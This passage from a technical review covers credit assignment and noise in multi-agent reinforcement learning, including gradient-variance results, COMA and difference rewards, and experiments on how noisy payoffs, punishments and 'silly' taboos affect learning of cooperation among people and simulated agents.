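Here Bᵢ is the largest possible size of ∇ log π for agent i. An agent's local advantage is how much better or worse its action is than its average action, given what the others did. εⱼ is the largest absolute local advantage agent j can have, and ε is the largest εⱼ of any agent. The bound grows linearly with the number of agents and quadratically with how much each can affect the return. The factor 1/(1 − γ²), which adds up the noise from later steps, is about 50 at γ = 0.99.

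The proof splits the advantage of a joint action into one contribution per agent. Suppose two agents earn 1 if both lift a table and nothing otherwise, and each lifts half the time, so the expected reward is 0.25. If one agent lifts, the expected reward rises to 0.5, a contribution of 0.25. If the other then lifts too, the reward is 1, a further contribution of 0.5. Together they make 0.75, which is how far the actual reward exceeds the average. In general,

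A(s, a) = Σᵢ Aⁱ(s, a¹, …, aⁱ⁻¹, aⁱ)

Each agent's contribution averages zero given the actions of the agents before it in the list, so the contributions are uncorrelated and their variances add. For the table, these variances are 1/16 and 2/16, which sum to the reward's variance of 3/16. Kuba and colleagues show that the contributions' variances never sum to more than the variances of the agents' local advantages do.

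The extra noise in agent i's centralised estimate comes from the difference between the expected return for the actual combination of actions and the average return for agent i's action. This difference is the joint advantage of the other n − 1 agents, so its variance is at most the sum of n − 1 terms. Multiplying by Bᵢ² and summing over the discounted steps gives the bound.

This is an upper limit, and the actual noise can be much lower. An agent that always does the same thing in a given state adds no noise, so the problem tends to be worst early in training, when all the agents are exploring. The theorem also assumes that both critics are exact. A real agent that learns alone has to estimate its average return from the same noisy experience, so the result doesn't mean that learning alone is easier.

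### Why variance can fall while learning gets harder

Lowe and colleagues give an example in which the variance of the gradient falls as agents are added, yet learning becomes much harder. Each of N agents chooses 0 or 1, at first with equal probability. They state the reward as 1 if all the agents choose the same action. With that reward, however, the true gradient at the starting point is zero, because the pull towards all ones cancels the pull towards all zeros. Their proof instead uses a reward that is 1 only if every agent chooses 1.

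With this second reward, a single sample points the right way only if all N agents happen to choose 1, which has probability 0.5ᴺ. Otherwise the reward is zero and the estimated gradient is zero too. The table gives the gradient for one agent's probability of choosing 1. (The published derivation drops a factor of 2 from the gradient, which doesn't affect the last column.)

| Agents | Chance that a sample points the right way | True gradient | Variance of one sample | Gradient divided by standard deviation |
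|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 0.063 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.0020 | 0.0039 | 0.031 |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | 0.0000019 | 0.0000038 | 0.00098 |

The group of 20 has the lowest variance, but its gradient has shrunk far more than its standard deviation. With N agents, the ratio of the gradient to the standard deviation (the signal-to-noise ratio) is 1/√(2ᴺ − 1) for a single sample, and averaging m samples multiplies it by √m. A ratio of 2 therefore takes about 4,100 samples with ten agents and about 4.2 million with twenty.

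The ratio is the better guide because rescaling a reward changes its variance without making learning much easier, as with the ratings of helpers and cheats. If the river cleaners receive the average contribution instead of the total, each agent's own effect and the noise from the others both shrink by a factor of N, so the number of trials stays at 2(N − 1).

The number of trials needed grows linearly with the size of the group in the game where contributions add up, but exponentially in the game where one defector can ruin the result for everyone. A norm that works only if everybody follows it is therefore much harder to discover by independent trial and error than one that does a little more good with each person who follows it.

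### Comparing the outcome with and without the agent

One remedy is to pay each agent for the difference it makes. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces these difference rewards to work by David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer in 2001. Agent i receives

Dⁱ = R(s, a) − R(s, a with agent i's action replaced by a default)

The second term doesn't depend on what the agent did, so any action that raises Dⁱ also raises the team's reward. In the river game, with "don't clean" as the default, the agent gets 1 for cleaning and 0 for not cleaning, and all the noise from the others disappears. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), covered in a later section, applies the same idea to teams of language models.

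In the game where everyone has to choose 1, difference rewards don't help. With 0 as the default action, the subtracted term is always zero, so each agent still receives the full team reward.

The designer also has to know the reward function or rerun the situation in a simulator, and pick a sensible default action. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) avoids the need for a default by subtracting the average reward over the actions the agent might have taken under its current policy. If the reward function is unknown, they train a network to predict it.

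Their method handles delayed effects badly, however. It adds up the differences from every step, which Castellini and colleagues argue amounts to subtracting an unbiased baseline. Their proof treats the whole baseline as independent of the agent's current action. That is true for a single step, but over several steps the baseline includes rewards from later states, which the action may have changed. Suppose an agent cleans the river now and its teammates pick more apples later. Each later comparison varies only the agent's action at that moment, and the river is already clean in both terms. The extra apples appear in both terms and cancel, so the agent gets no credit for cleaning.

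COMA, one of the algorithms that failed in the Manitokan task, avoids this problem by comparing predicted returns instead of immediate rewards. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, train one critic Q on the actions of all the agents and give each agent the credit

Aⁱ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ_b πⁱ(b) Q(s, a with agent i's action replaced by b)

The sum is a baseline that holds everyone else's actions fixed. The critic takes the others' actions as input and outputs one value for each of the agent's own actions, so for five agents with ten actions each, it needs 10 outputs instead of 100,000. In battles in the video game StarCraft, where each agent controlled one unit and saw little of the field, COMA did better on average than the other multi-agent actor-critic methods tested.

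Kuba and colleagues prove that with this baseline the excess variance is at most (εᵢBᵢ)²/(1 − γ²), which doesn't contain the number of agents. The bound again assumes an exact critic. Castellini and colleagues explain that a critic is hard to train in practice with more than a few agents, because it learns partly from its own changing predictions and because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

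Although COMA's baseline limits the noise from others, it isn't the best possible baseline. The optimal one, which Kuba and colleagues derive, gives more weight to actions that would change the policy's parameters more:

b* = E[ Q ‖∇ log πⁱ‖² ] / E[ ‖∇ log πⁱ‖² ]

The optimal baseline gives extra weight to actions whose log-probabilities have large gradients, which tend to be the actions the agent rarely takes. "Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients" gives an example in which an agent picks three actions with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the returns are 2, 1 and 100. COMA's baseline is the average return weighted by those probabilities, 11.7, while a version of the optimal baseline that takes less computation is about 43.7. The variance of the gradient is 1,015 with COMA's baseline and 673 with the other. In StarCraft II, adding this second baseline to a multi-agent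 version of PPO raised the win rate on one difficult map from zero to 90%.

No baseline of this kind can remove all the noise from other agents, because it only affects the variance that comes from the agent's own choice once the others' actions are fixed. That is enough in the river game, but in the game where everyone has to choose 1, the others' actions determine whether the agent's choice matters at all. There, even with a perfect critic, COMA's baseline only halves the number of samples needed, which is roughly the effect of removing one agent from the group. The remaining noise comes from variation in how much the agent's choice matters, which even the optimal baseline does not reduce.

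### Guidance from a model of the system

Engineers often know what a well-run system looks like, even if they don't know what each part should do. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, use this knowledge to give each agent a signal that hardly depends on the others. Let x be the state of the system, such as the load on every server in a data centre, and x̃ a reference state from an engineering model. The deviation is

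d = ½ ‖x − x̃‖²

If agent i's action changes x by zⁱ, its effect on the deviation of x from the reference x̃ is approximately the inner product ⟨x − x̃, zⁱ⟩. Suppose an agent puts a task of size 2 on a server, bringing its load to 13, and the reference load is 10. The product is (13 − 10) × 2 = 6, which is positive, so the update makes this choice less likely. The agent doesn't need to work out which of a thousand other decisions slowed the system down.

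The algorithm combines this guidance with the ordinary policy gradient, with a weight α between 0 and 1:

(1 − α)∇J − α∇G

where G is the expected deviation. Yang and Liu prove that with the best choice of α, the variance falls from O(N), growing in proportion to the number of agents, to O(1), staying below a fixed limit. They also prove that the guidance leaves the points where learning settles unchanged. The proofs rest on three main assumptions:

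- Each part of the system changes by only a limited amount per step, however many agents there are.
- The reference doesn't depend on the agents' policies.
- Moving towards the reference always improves the agents' shared objective.

In a simple congestion game, the variance of the ordinary gradient rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500. The variance of the guidance levelled off at about 2.

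The best α approaches 1 as the group grows, so a very large group learns almost entirely from the engineering model rather than from its actual reward. If α is fixed at 0.9, as in the large experiments, the ordinary gradient still contributes 1% of its variance. In the congestion game with 1,500 agents, that 1% would be about 57, far more than the guidance contributes, and it would keep growing with N. The O(1) result therefore doesn't hold for a fixed α, although Yang and Liu rely on it for their claim that the number of training steps is independent of the number of agents.

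The experimental results are nevertheless strong. The agents either assigned computing jobs to servers or controlled power generators. With up to 1,500 agents, they came within 10% of their final reward in fewer than ten episodes on average. In job scheduling with ten agents, the method reached a reward of −9.69, while MAPPO and IPPO reached about −29 after training for 2.5 times as many episodes. A central scheduler that could see every server did better than the method with ten agents, but with 1,500 agents the method scored slightly higher in testing, at −10.41 compared with −10.66.

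The reference for job scheduling loads each server in proportion to its capacity. Yang and Liu prove that moving towards this reference makes the load more even. It is a further assumption that a more even load improves the real objective, which also includes delays and energy use.

### Whether a social norm could supply the reference

Yang and Liu suggest references for other engineered systems, such as road traffic and communication networks, but not for social behaviour. Some norms do protect something measurable, such as the number of apples in a patch in Commons Harvest. A designer who knows how apples grow back could calculate how many should remain in each patch. Eating an apple lowers the count by one, so an agent that ate from a depleted patch could get a clear signal immediately, whatever other agents were doing.

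Conventions are harder because two references can be equally good. If half the drivers keep left and half keep right, which side to aim for depends on what the other drivers are likely to do. If nearly everyone already keeps left, moving towards keeping right causes accidents. For reciprocity, it isn't even clear what the state x would be, because whether somebody ought to help depends on who helped whom before.

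Whoever sets the reference must also already know that the norm is good for the group, because the agents no longer learn this from their rewards. Guidance towards a pointless rule would be just as noise-free as guidance towards a useful one.

Social dilemmas pose a further difficulty because all these methods assume that the agents share one reward. Under that assumption, a clearer signal helps each agent maximize the reward it already has. In a social dilemma, guidance towards a sustainable stock of apples would push an agent to act against its own return, which adds a new incentive. Difference rewards that a designer calculates from the whole group's income would also add one.

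### Smaller teams

A designer can also reduce the noise by changing whose rewards an agent receives. Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, study agents that learn separately but share their rewards equally within a team of n:

team reward = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ)/n

In the basic example, visiting one place makes a reward available at another, but the visit itself earns nothing. An agent on its own therefore gets no immediate reward for going there, while an agent with teammates may get a share of a reward that one of them is collecting at the time. If each teammate is independently collecting half the time, the chance that at least one of them is doing so is 50% with one teammate and 87.5% with three.

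Radke and colleagues prove that an agent in a larger team is more likely to receive a reward when it does something useful. They assume that the agents start with random policies and eventually explore everything, that any agent can collect rewards during the episode, and that the useful action would earn an agent without a team the lowest possible reward. But an agent may also receive a share of its teammates' rewards while doing something useless, so a higher chance of reward doesn't by itself show the agent which action was useful.

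They measure the information in an action by how much the distribution of returns after it differs from the distribution across all the agent's actions in that state. Their second theorem shows that this information falls to zero as the team grows without limit, because the average of many rewards settles near a constant. They treat the teammates' rewards as independent draws from the same distribution, which suits untrained agents better than coordinated ones.

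Here too, the signal-to-noise ratio matters more than the variance alone. Suppose helping lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises the reward of each of three neighbours by 1, and every agent's reward also includes unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 5. As a team grows, it adds the three neighbours first and then strangers.

| Team size | Effect of helping on the team's total | Standard deviation of the total | Trials needed of each action |
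|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 5 | 200, to learn not to help |
| 2 | 0 | 7.1 | No effect to detect |
| 3 | +1 | 8.7 | 600 |
| 4 | +2 | 10 | 200 |
| 16 | +2 | 20 | 800 |
| 100 | +2 | 50 | 5,000 |

Increasing the team size up to four changes the incentive, because the team then includes more of the people who benefit. (Reward redistribution, covered in a later section, works the same way.) Beyond four, each new member adds only noise. In this example, the best team includes only the people the action affects, and all of them.

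Small teams also did best in experiments by Radke and colleagues. In a version of their basic example with two extra, useless places, a single agent earned 25.2% of the best possible reward and a team of two earned 66.5%, while larger teams strayed further from the optimal behaviour. In Clean Up, teams of two and four earned the most. In a team of four, two agents cleaned different halves of the river while the others picked apples. In a team of six, three agents cleaned, but two of them worked on the same stretch. In Neural MMO, a large simulated world where agents had to gather food and water, a lone agent earned nothing and teams of two to four did best.

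In all three environments the team was the whole population, so a larger team also meant more agents in the same space. A repeated prisoner's dilemma with a fixed population of 30 avoids this problem. Agents without teammates learned to defect, but a single teammate was enough for them to learn to cooperate, even though they met that teammate in only about 3% of games. When all 30 formed one team, cooperating still raised the team's total by 4, but this was only 0.13 per member, and the agents ended up choosing more or less at random.

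## How noisy payoffs affect whether cooperation is learned

Payoffs can be noisy even when everyone sees what everyone else does. Two farmers who help each other with the harvest know the help was mutual, but hail may still destroy one farmer's crop. In *The Speed of Learning in Noisy Games*, Bereby-Meyer and Roth (2006) tested how this kind of noise affects cooperation. They had people play a prisoner's dilemma with either sure or random payoffs that had the same average.

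Bereby-Meyer and Roth started from partial reinforcement, which means rewarding an action only some of the time. Psychologists had long known that it slows learning. William Jenkins and Julian Stanley concluded this in a 1950 review, although they added that partially rewarded learners may catch up if training lasts long enough. Bereby-Meyer and Roth therefore expected noisy payoffs to slow down whatever a game teaches. Noise should prolong cooperation when experience teaches people to defect, and slow its growth when experience teaches them to cooperate.

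### One game, with and without a lottery

The table gives a player's payoff in cents.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| Player defects | 17.5 | 7.5 |

Cooperating cost a player 7 cents and gave the partner 10 cents, whatever the partner did. Some players received their payoffs in cents with certainty. For others, each payoff in cents became a percentage chance of winning $1, so two cooperators each had a 10.5% chance, in separate draws. All players saw the payoff table and learned after each round what their partner had done. In the variance identity, the lottery adds noise variance without changing the signal variance.

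The lottery also gives players something new to react to, such as a run of losses. To find out whether that alone changed behaviour, the researchers added a third condition in which players received the sure amounts and also saw the results of lotteries that didn't affect their earnings. Economists call such irrelevant random events "sunspots".

The lottery added a lot of noise. Suppose an agent learns only from its own payoffs and its partners cooperate half the time. By the two-standard-error rule, it needs about 4 trials of each action to detect the 7-cent advantage of defecting when payoffs are sure, and about 130 when it plays the lottery for the dollar. The lottery makes up at least 95% of the noise here, whereas the repayment lottery was a small part of it in the earlier example of helping. The people in the experiment could have worked out the advantage from the table instead of learning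 it this way.

### Noise slows the learning of defection

In the first experiment, 172 people played 200 rounds, with a new partner in each round. Nobody could reward or punish a partner later, so defecting always paid more. All groups began with similar levels of cooperation. Cooperation fell to about 10% within 20 rounds with sure payoffs, but took 180 rounds to fall that far with the lottery. The difference was statistically significant in each of the first nine blocks of 20 rounds. Players who saw sunspots behaved like those with plain sure payoffs, so the slower decline came from the noise in the rewards, not the extra information.

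Over a whole session, the lottery hardly changed what people stood to earn. Someone who cooperated with cooperators for 200 rounds would have made $21 with sure payoffs and an average of $21 (standard deviation $4.30) with the lottery. An economist who modelled the game by its expected payoffs would have predicted the same behaviour in both groups.

### Noise slows the learning of cooperation

In the second experiment, 198 people played 20 games of ten rounds each, keeping the same partner within a game. They knew how long each game would last. Cooperating early could now benefit a player, because the partner might cooperate in return. The table shows how many people cooperated in the first and last rounds of a game, and how this changed from the first game to the twentieth.

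| Condition | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Sure payoffs | 61% → 93% | 22% → 7% |
| Sure payoffs with sunspots | 61% → 92% | 26% → 4% |
| Lottery | 40% → 48% | 40% → 10% |

When payoffs were certain, people learned to cooperate early and defect at the end. When payoffs depended on a lottery, they also learned to defect at the end, but the small rise in early cooperation wasn't statistically significant.

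The players' reactions to luck help explain this. After a round in which both had cooperated, lottery players cooperated again 83% of the time if they had won the dollar and 68% of the time if they hadn't. They had seen their partner cooperate in both cases, and they knew the odds. Among players who saw sunspots, the figures were 87% and 85%. Two cooperators each win only 10.5% of the time, so if they decided independently, mutual cooperation had about a 48% chance of surviving another round under the lottery, compared with 73% under sunspots.

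The lottery raised cooperation in one experiment and lowered it in the other, so dislike of risk doesn't explain the results. Envy of a luckier partner doesn't explain them either, because after mutual cooperation, players who had lost while their partner won cooperated again 79% of the time, almost as often as when both had won (81%).

### The feedback loop between learners

Noise hindered learning more in the repeated game because the value of cooperating there depends on what other players have learned. Bereby-Meyer and Roth describe "a feedback loop between what players learn and what there is to learn". If others are slow to start cooperating, an early cooperator earns less, so everyone has less reason to cooperate and learns to do so even more slowly.

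A simplified version of their game shows how strong the loop can be. Suppose everyone plays either tit-for-tat or constant defection for ten rounds. Two tit-for-tat players earn 105 cents each, and two defectors earn 75 each. When the two types meet, the tit-for-tat player earns 68 and the defector earns 85. If a share q of partners play tit-for-tat, playing it earns an average of 27q − 7 cents more per game than defecting, which is positive once q exceeds about 26%. The table shows how many games an agent must play with each strategy to detect this difference in its own earnings.

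| Partners playing tit-for-tat | Average gain from tit-for-tat | Games needed, sure payoffs | Games needed, lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.6 cents | 370, to learn to defect | 22,000, to learn to defect |
| 40% | +3.8 cents | 98 | 4,200 |
| 60% | +9.2 cents | 17 | 750 |
| 90% | +17.3 cents | 2 | 225 |

With sure payoffs, a group that starts at 60% can learn quickly, and each person who switches to tit-for-tat makes learning easier for the rest. With the lottery, hardly anyone learns anything in 20 games, so the group stays where learning is slow. But defecting in the last round gains 7 cents whatever the others have learned, which may be why lottery players did learn to defect there. A later section covers algorithms designed to avoid getting stuck in this way by modelling how their co-players learn.

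The loop also makes the unequal starting levels in the experiment a more serious problem. In the first round, before anyone had received a payoff, 61% of the 74 people with sure payoffs cooperated, but only 40% of the 52 people with the lottery did. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Slow learning can't have caused it, so the description of the lottery may have put some people off cooperating. In the simplified game, starting at 40% instead of 60% makes cooperation almost six times slower to learn, even with sure payoffs.

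Bereby-Meyer and Roth reply that the difference remains if one compares only the sessions that started at 50%. This is thin evidence, because only two sessions with sure payoffs and one with the lottery qualify. But their case is strengthened by two other findings. Lottery players also reacted to their own wins and losses, and noise had the opposite effect in one-shot play, where the groups started level. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly secure, though its size in the repeated game remains uncertain.

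*Bayesian analysis of deterministic and stochastic prisoner's dilemma games* (2009) also reports that people cooperated much more when payoffs were certain. The experiment compared an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with games in which two people decided whether to invest in protection against a shared risk of loss. Investing counted as cooperating. When payoffs were uncertain, people responded to their own losses as well as to what their counterpart had done.

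### Mistaken and misread actions

In many real interactions, people don't see what their partner did and have to infer it from the result. Evans and Sesmero, in *Noisy Payoffs in Prisoner’s Dilemma*, found that noisy payoffs reduced cooperation in a repeated game of this kind. Their evidence suggests that noise led players to misjudge their partners' actions, which made it harder to defect only against those who had defected. Such misjudgment is a failure to assign credit to the right agent, whereas the lottery players were swayed by luck even though they knew what their partners had done.

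Noise can also affect the actions themselves. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play repeated games in which a computer sometimes reversed a player's move. Each game had a 7/8 chance of continuing after every round. Players knew the error rate and learned when their own move had been reversed, but not when their partner's had. At an error rate of 1/8, a partner who always tries to cooperate has about a two in three chance of defecting by mistake at least once in eight rounds.

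After one mistaken defection, two players who strictly reciprocate by playing tit-for-tat take turns retaliating, and a second mistake can leave both defecting. Many people in the experiment avoided this by being lenient. When cooperating gave the partner four times what it cost, players overlooked a partner's first defection 42% of the time in games without errors, 77% at an error rate of 1/16, and 66% at 1/8. They were also more willing to return to cooperation after punishing a partner in games with errors than in games without them. Several common strategies waited for two or three defections in a row before retaliating.

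Leniency sustained cooperation at an error rate of 1/16 but less well at 1/8. Overall cooperation was 78% without errors, 82% at 1/16 and 59% at 1/8. First-round cooperation changed less (83%, 87% and 76%), so errors mostly damaged cooperation that had already begun. The payoff lottery kept people from learning to cooperate in the first place. But the two games offered different incentives, since cooperating in the lottery game gave the partner only about 1.4 times what it cost the cooperator.

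Mistakes can also change the incentive to cooperate. When Fudenberg and colleagues reduced the ratio of benefit to cost to 1.5, constant defection was the only equilibrium at an error rate of 1/8, so better learning couldn't have restored cooperation. People cooperated 32% of the time. Without errors, cooperation would have been an equilibrium at that ratio, because the threat of permanent defection is enough to deter cheating when games continue with probability 7/8. A payoff lottery with the same averages doesn't change the expected incentive, but makes it harder to detect.

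### Punishments of unpredictable size

Noise in a sanction can do harm even when the average sanction stays the same. In *The cost of noise*, Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak (2022) had 320 people play in groups of four that changed every round. Each person received 10 units of money and chose how much to put into a common fund, which the researchers doubled and shared out equally. Players could then pay to fine one another. In the control condition, each unit spent on punishment cost its target exactly 3 units. In the other conditions, the cost was random with an average of 3, ranging from 2 to 4, 1 to 5, or 0 to 6.

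Average earnings fell from 10.1 units per round in the control condition to 5.6 in the noisiest condition. People contributed less and punished more, and the chance of punishing at least one other player rose from 35% to 53%. Spending on punishing people who had contributed more than the punisher rose from 0.42 to 0.93 units. Noise no longer significantly predicted contributions once the researchers controlled for punishment and for how much each group contributed at the start.

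Varying the fine between 2 and 4 cut the share of people contributing at least 8 units from 62% to 35%. Slower learning probably isn't the main reason, because a fine in that range is still fairly predictable. Salahshour and colleagues suggest that random fines strike people as unfair and provoke spite, although they didn't design the experiment to test this. A policy gradient learner has no sense of unfairness unless a designer builds one in, so this result may not carry over to it. The lottery results are more relevant to such learners because they concern how rewards reinforce actions.

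### Noise that only delays the lesson

Bravo and Mertikopoulos (2014), in *On the Robustness of Learning in Games with Stochastically Perturbed Payoff Observations*, study a family of learning methods that includes exponential learning. An exponential learner keeps a running total of the payoffs to each action and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of those totals. Bravo and Mertikopoulos prove that, at any level of noise, the probability of choosing a dominated action almost surely falls to zero over time. A dominated action is one that pays less than some alternative whatever the other players do.

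The proof compares how fast the alternative's lead grows with how fast noise accumulates. If the alternative's payoff is at least m higher per unit of time, its lead in the running totals grows at least as fast as mt, where t is the time elapsed. The accumulated noise grows only slightly faster than √t, so the lead eventually outgrows it. The time until the dominated action is reliably rare still depends on noise, growing with the noise variance divided by m², much as in the two-standard-error rule.

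This agrees with the one-shot experiment, in which cooperating was the dominated action and the lottery players abandoned it, though after 180 rounds instead of 20. The theorem doesn't determine the outcome of the repeated game, because tit-for-tat earns more than constant defection against some partners and less against others. Bravo and Mertikopoulos also prove that strict equilibria, in which any player who switched alone would do worse, remain stable under noise, so learners that start close enough to one will probably settle there. In the simplified game above, universal tit-for-tat and universal defection are both strict equilibria, so early noise can affect which one a group reaches.

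The theorem also assumes that agents observe a noisy payoff for every action, including those they didn't take, so it doesn't cover agents that see only the results of their own choices.

### When brief testing keeps cooperation alive

*Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich, 2021) describes a model in which noise sustains cooperation permanently. People in a large population occasionally test each action k times, each time against a new random opponent, and adopt the one with the higher average payoff. The noise comes entirely from which opponents they happen to meet.

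Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. Defecting against a cooperator gives 1 + g, and cooperating against a defector gives −l. For a person who tries each action once, cooperation gives the higher payoff only if they met a cooperator while cooperating and a defector while defecting. If a share p of the population cooperates, this happens with probability p(1 − p), which is less than p, so cooperation dies out.

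With two or more tests, and with g and l both below 1/(k − 1), cooperation wins whenever the person happened to meet more cooperators while cooperating than while defecting. For k = 2, the share of cooperators is steady when

2p(1 − p)³ + p²(1 − p²) = p

The first term is the chance of meeting one cooperator while cooperating and none while defecting. The second is the chance of meeting two cooperators while cooperating and at most one while defecting. The nonzero solution is about 28%, and the population moves towards it from any mixed starting point. The share rises to 33% for k = 3 and 47% for k = 100, but always stays below 50%.

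The cooperators in this model are making a mistake, because each would earn more by defecting. As in one-shot play with the lottery, noise preserves cooperation by hiding the advantage of defecting. The effect lasts because people act on a few tests and never add to them, whereas the players in the experiment built up 200 rounds of experience. With g and l fixed, enough tests reveal the advantage and defection takes over again. The effect also requires that advantage to be small. Rescaled to this model, Bereby-Meyer and Roth's payoffs give g and l values of about 2.3, for which universal defection is stable however many tests people make.

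### When slower reports help partners cooperate

Delaying information can also support cooperation. In *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991) analyse long-term partners who can't observe each other's actions perfectly. They compare three changes: a lower interest rate, which makes the future count for more, shorter periods between decisions, and shorter delays in reporting information. If partners observe actions perfectly, all three changes have the same effect. If they don't, a lower interest rate always widens the scope for cooperation, while the other two changes narrow it when the interest rate is low.

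An example with made-up numbers shows how less frequent reports can help. Suppose a partner can save 1 unit of effort by shirking for a month. Bad results occur in 10% of months when the partner works and 20% of months when the partner shirks. With monthly reports, a penalty of 10 after every bad result is just enough to deter shirking, but an honest partner loses an average of 1 unit a month to undeserved penalties. If reports come every two months, the penalty can apply only when both months went badly. Shirking in one month raises the chance of this from 1% to 2%, so the penalty has to be 100, but an honest partner now loses an average of only 1 unit every two months. The delay is necessary because a partner who knew the first month had gone well could shirk in the second without risk.

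This result holds in equilibrium, where the partners already know the odds and the penalties. A learner that has to discover them by trial and error does worse when reports are less frequent. With monthly reports, it needs about 100 months of working and 100 of shirking to detect the extra penalties that shirking brings. With reports every two months, it needs about 1,180 two-month periods with no shirking and as many with one month of shirking, because the penalties are much larger and rarer.

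## Taboos that replace a delayed harm with a prompt punishment

Some customs protect people from harms that develop too slowly for anyone to trace to their cause. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Latin American groups that add a handful of ash when they cook maize. The ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, a disease that can lead to dementia and death. The cooks generally can't explain the practice except as tradition. But a young cook who forgets the ash may be scolded the same day, long before any symptoms appear.

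*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022) uses a simulation to test whether punishment can teach a group to avoid a slow poison. It reports that the group learns faster with a second, pointless taboo.

### The foraging game

Eight agents, drawn from a population of 12, forage for 1,000 steps on a small grid. Berries come in 24 colours, and there are enough that the agents don't have to compete. Each berry is worth 4 points, but the pink ones are poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent eats a pink berry, every berry it eats is worth only 1 point. Nothing in the game shows which agents are poisoned.

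Agents can punish one another with a beam. The agent that uses it loses 20 points, and the target loses 35. The three conditions differ in which berries are taboo.

| Condition | Taboo berries | Reward for punishing an eater |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | None | None |
| Important rule | Pink | 35 points |
| Silly rule | Pink and one harmless colour | 35 points |

An agent that eats a taboo berry changes colour on the other agents' screens but not on its own. If it could see its own mark, it would know at once which berry caused it. Whoever punishes a marked agent nets 15 points (35 − 20), and the mark disappears. The group loses 20 points from each justified punishment and 55 from each mistaken one.

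Clean Up is a social dilemma, but this game isn't, because eating a pink berry harms only the eater. The taboo has to solve a credit assignment problem instead.

### Why the poison alone teaches nothing

The agents have a good reason to avoid pink berries even without a taboo. Suppose an agent eats one berry every five steps. The poison then costs it 3/5 = 0.6 points per step, starting 100 steps later. With the discount factor that Köster and colleagues used, γ = 0.99, the loss at the moment of eating is worth about

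0.6 × γ¹⁰⁰/(1 − γ) ≈ 22 points

The berry gives only 4 points. But an agent gains less by skipping one pink berry if it will soon eat another. An agent that ignores colour eats a pink berry about once in every 24, so skipping one only postpones the poison and saves about 12 points.

The agent also eats about 20 other berries between the pink berry and its first effect. The learning algorithm made the link even harder to find because it trained on sequences of 100 steps, so a pink berry and its first effect never appeared in the same sequence. The agent could connect them only through its own estimates of future reward.

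Without a rule, the time agents spent poisoned didn't fall over the whole of training, about a billion steps. This failure may be partly due to the choice of algorithm. Temporal Value Transport, which passes credit directly back to remembered events, might have done better.

### Enforcement comes before compliance

Under a taboo, the agents first learned to stop punishing unmarked agents. An agent that punishes everyone gains reward overall only if more than 20/35, or 57%, of its targets are marked. Next, the agents became better at punishing marked agents, and the number of justified punishments rose sharply. Finally, they began to eat fewer taboo berries, and punishments fell again because there were fewer offenders.

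Enforcement has to come first because without it, the eater isn't punished. The next table shows how much easier a taboo is to learn as punishment becomes more certain. It uses an assumed standard deviation of 10 for the agent's return from other events and leaves out the poison and the value of the berry.

| Chance of punishment | Average loss from eating | Trials needed of each action |
|---|---|---|
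| 10% | 3.5 | about 100 |
| 20% | 7 | 32 |
| 50% | 17.5 | 7 |
| 90% | 31.5 | 1 or 2 |

At 50%, the uncertainty about punishment adds a variance of 306, three times as much as everything else. The agent still learns much faster than at 10%, because the average loss is five times larger.

In both conditions with a taboo, agents soon spent less time poisoned than they did without one. After the initial learning, the group also earned more total reward than it did without a taboo, even after subtracting all the losses from punishment. If agents eat one berry every five steps, a justified punishment makes up for the reward it takes away if it prevents about 33 steps of poisoning.

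To check what individual agents had learned, Köster and colleagues copied them at 20 points in training and put each copy in an otherwise empty room with a single berry or a single marked agent. The copies had 30 steps to act and did not learn during the test. Agents trained under either taboo came to avoid the pink berry, while those trained without a rule did not. These tests show that the agents responded to particular colours, which a drop in poisoning alone would not show, because a group could also reduce poisoning by moving slowly and eating less of everything.

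### How a pointless taboo helps

Agents spent even less time poisoned when there was a second taboo on a harmless berry. In the single-object tests, they also avoided the pink berry more strongly and punished marked agents more readily.

Köster and colleagues attribute this to a difference between enforcing rules and complying with them. To enforce a taboo, an agent must notice a marked agent, chase it and aim, whichever berry the offender ate. To comply, it must recognise the forbidden berry, and knowing one taboo colour doesn't identify another. Practice at enforcing one rule therefore improves enforcement of the other, but practice at complying carries over much less.

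Early in training, agents eat berries of every colour, so about one in 24 of the berries they eat breaks a taboo if there is a single taboo, and one in 12 if there are two. The second taboo therefore gives agents twice as much practice at punishing. They then punish offenders, including those who eat the pink berry, more quickly and reliably, so the whole group learns to avoid that berry sooner. Late in training, groups with two taboos ate fewer taboo berries in total than groups with one, although twice as many colours were off limits.

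The extra taboo raised total earnings only temporarily. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten equal stages and compared 15 populations with one taboo to 15 with two. The populations with two taboos earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth stages (p = 0.0005, 0.003 and 0.022), but only the first two of these results remain significant after correcting for ten tests. Later, the extra taboo no longer improved earnings, though it still reduced poisoning. Every punishment for eating a harmless berry still lowers the group's total by 20 points.

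If practice at punishing is what matters, populations that punished more in the first fifth of training should have spent less time poisoned in the second fifth. The correlation was strong with one taboo (−0.79). With two taboos it was −0.39, which is not statistically significant and, with 15 populations, is compatible with anything from a strong relationship to none. The single-object tests gave −0.86 with one taboo and −0.46 with two.

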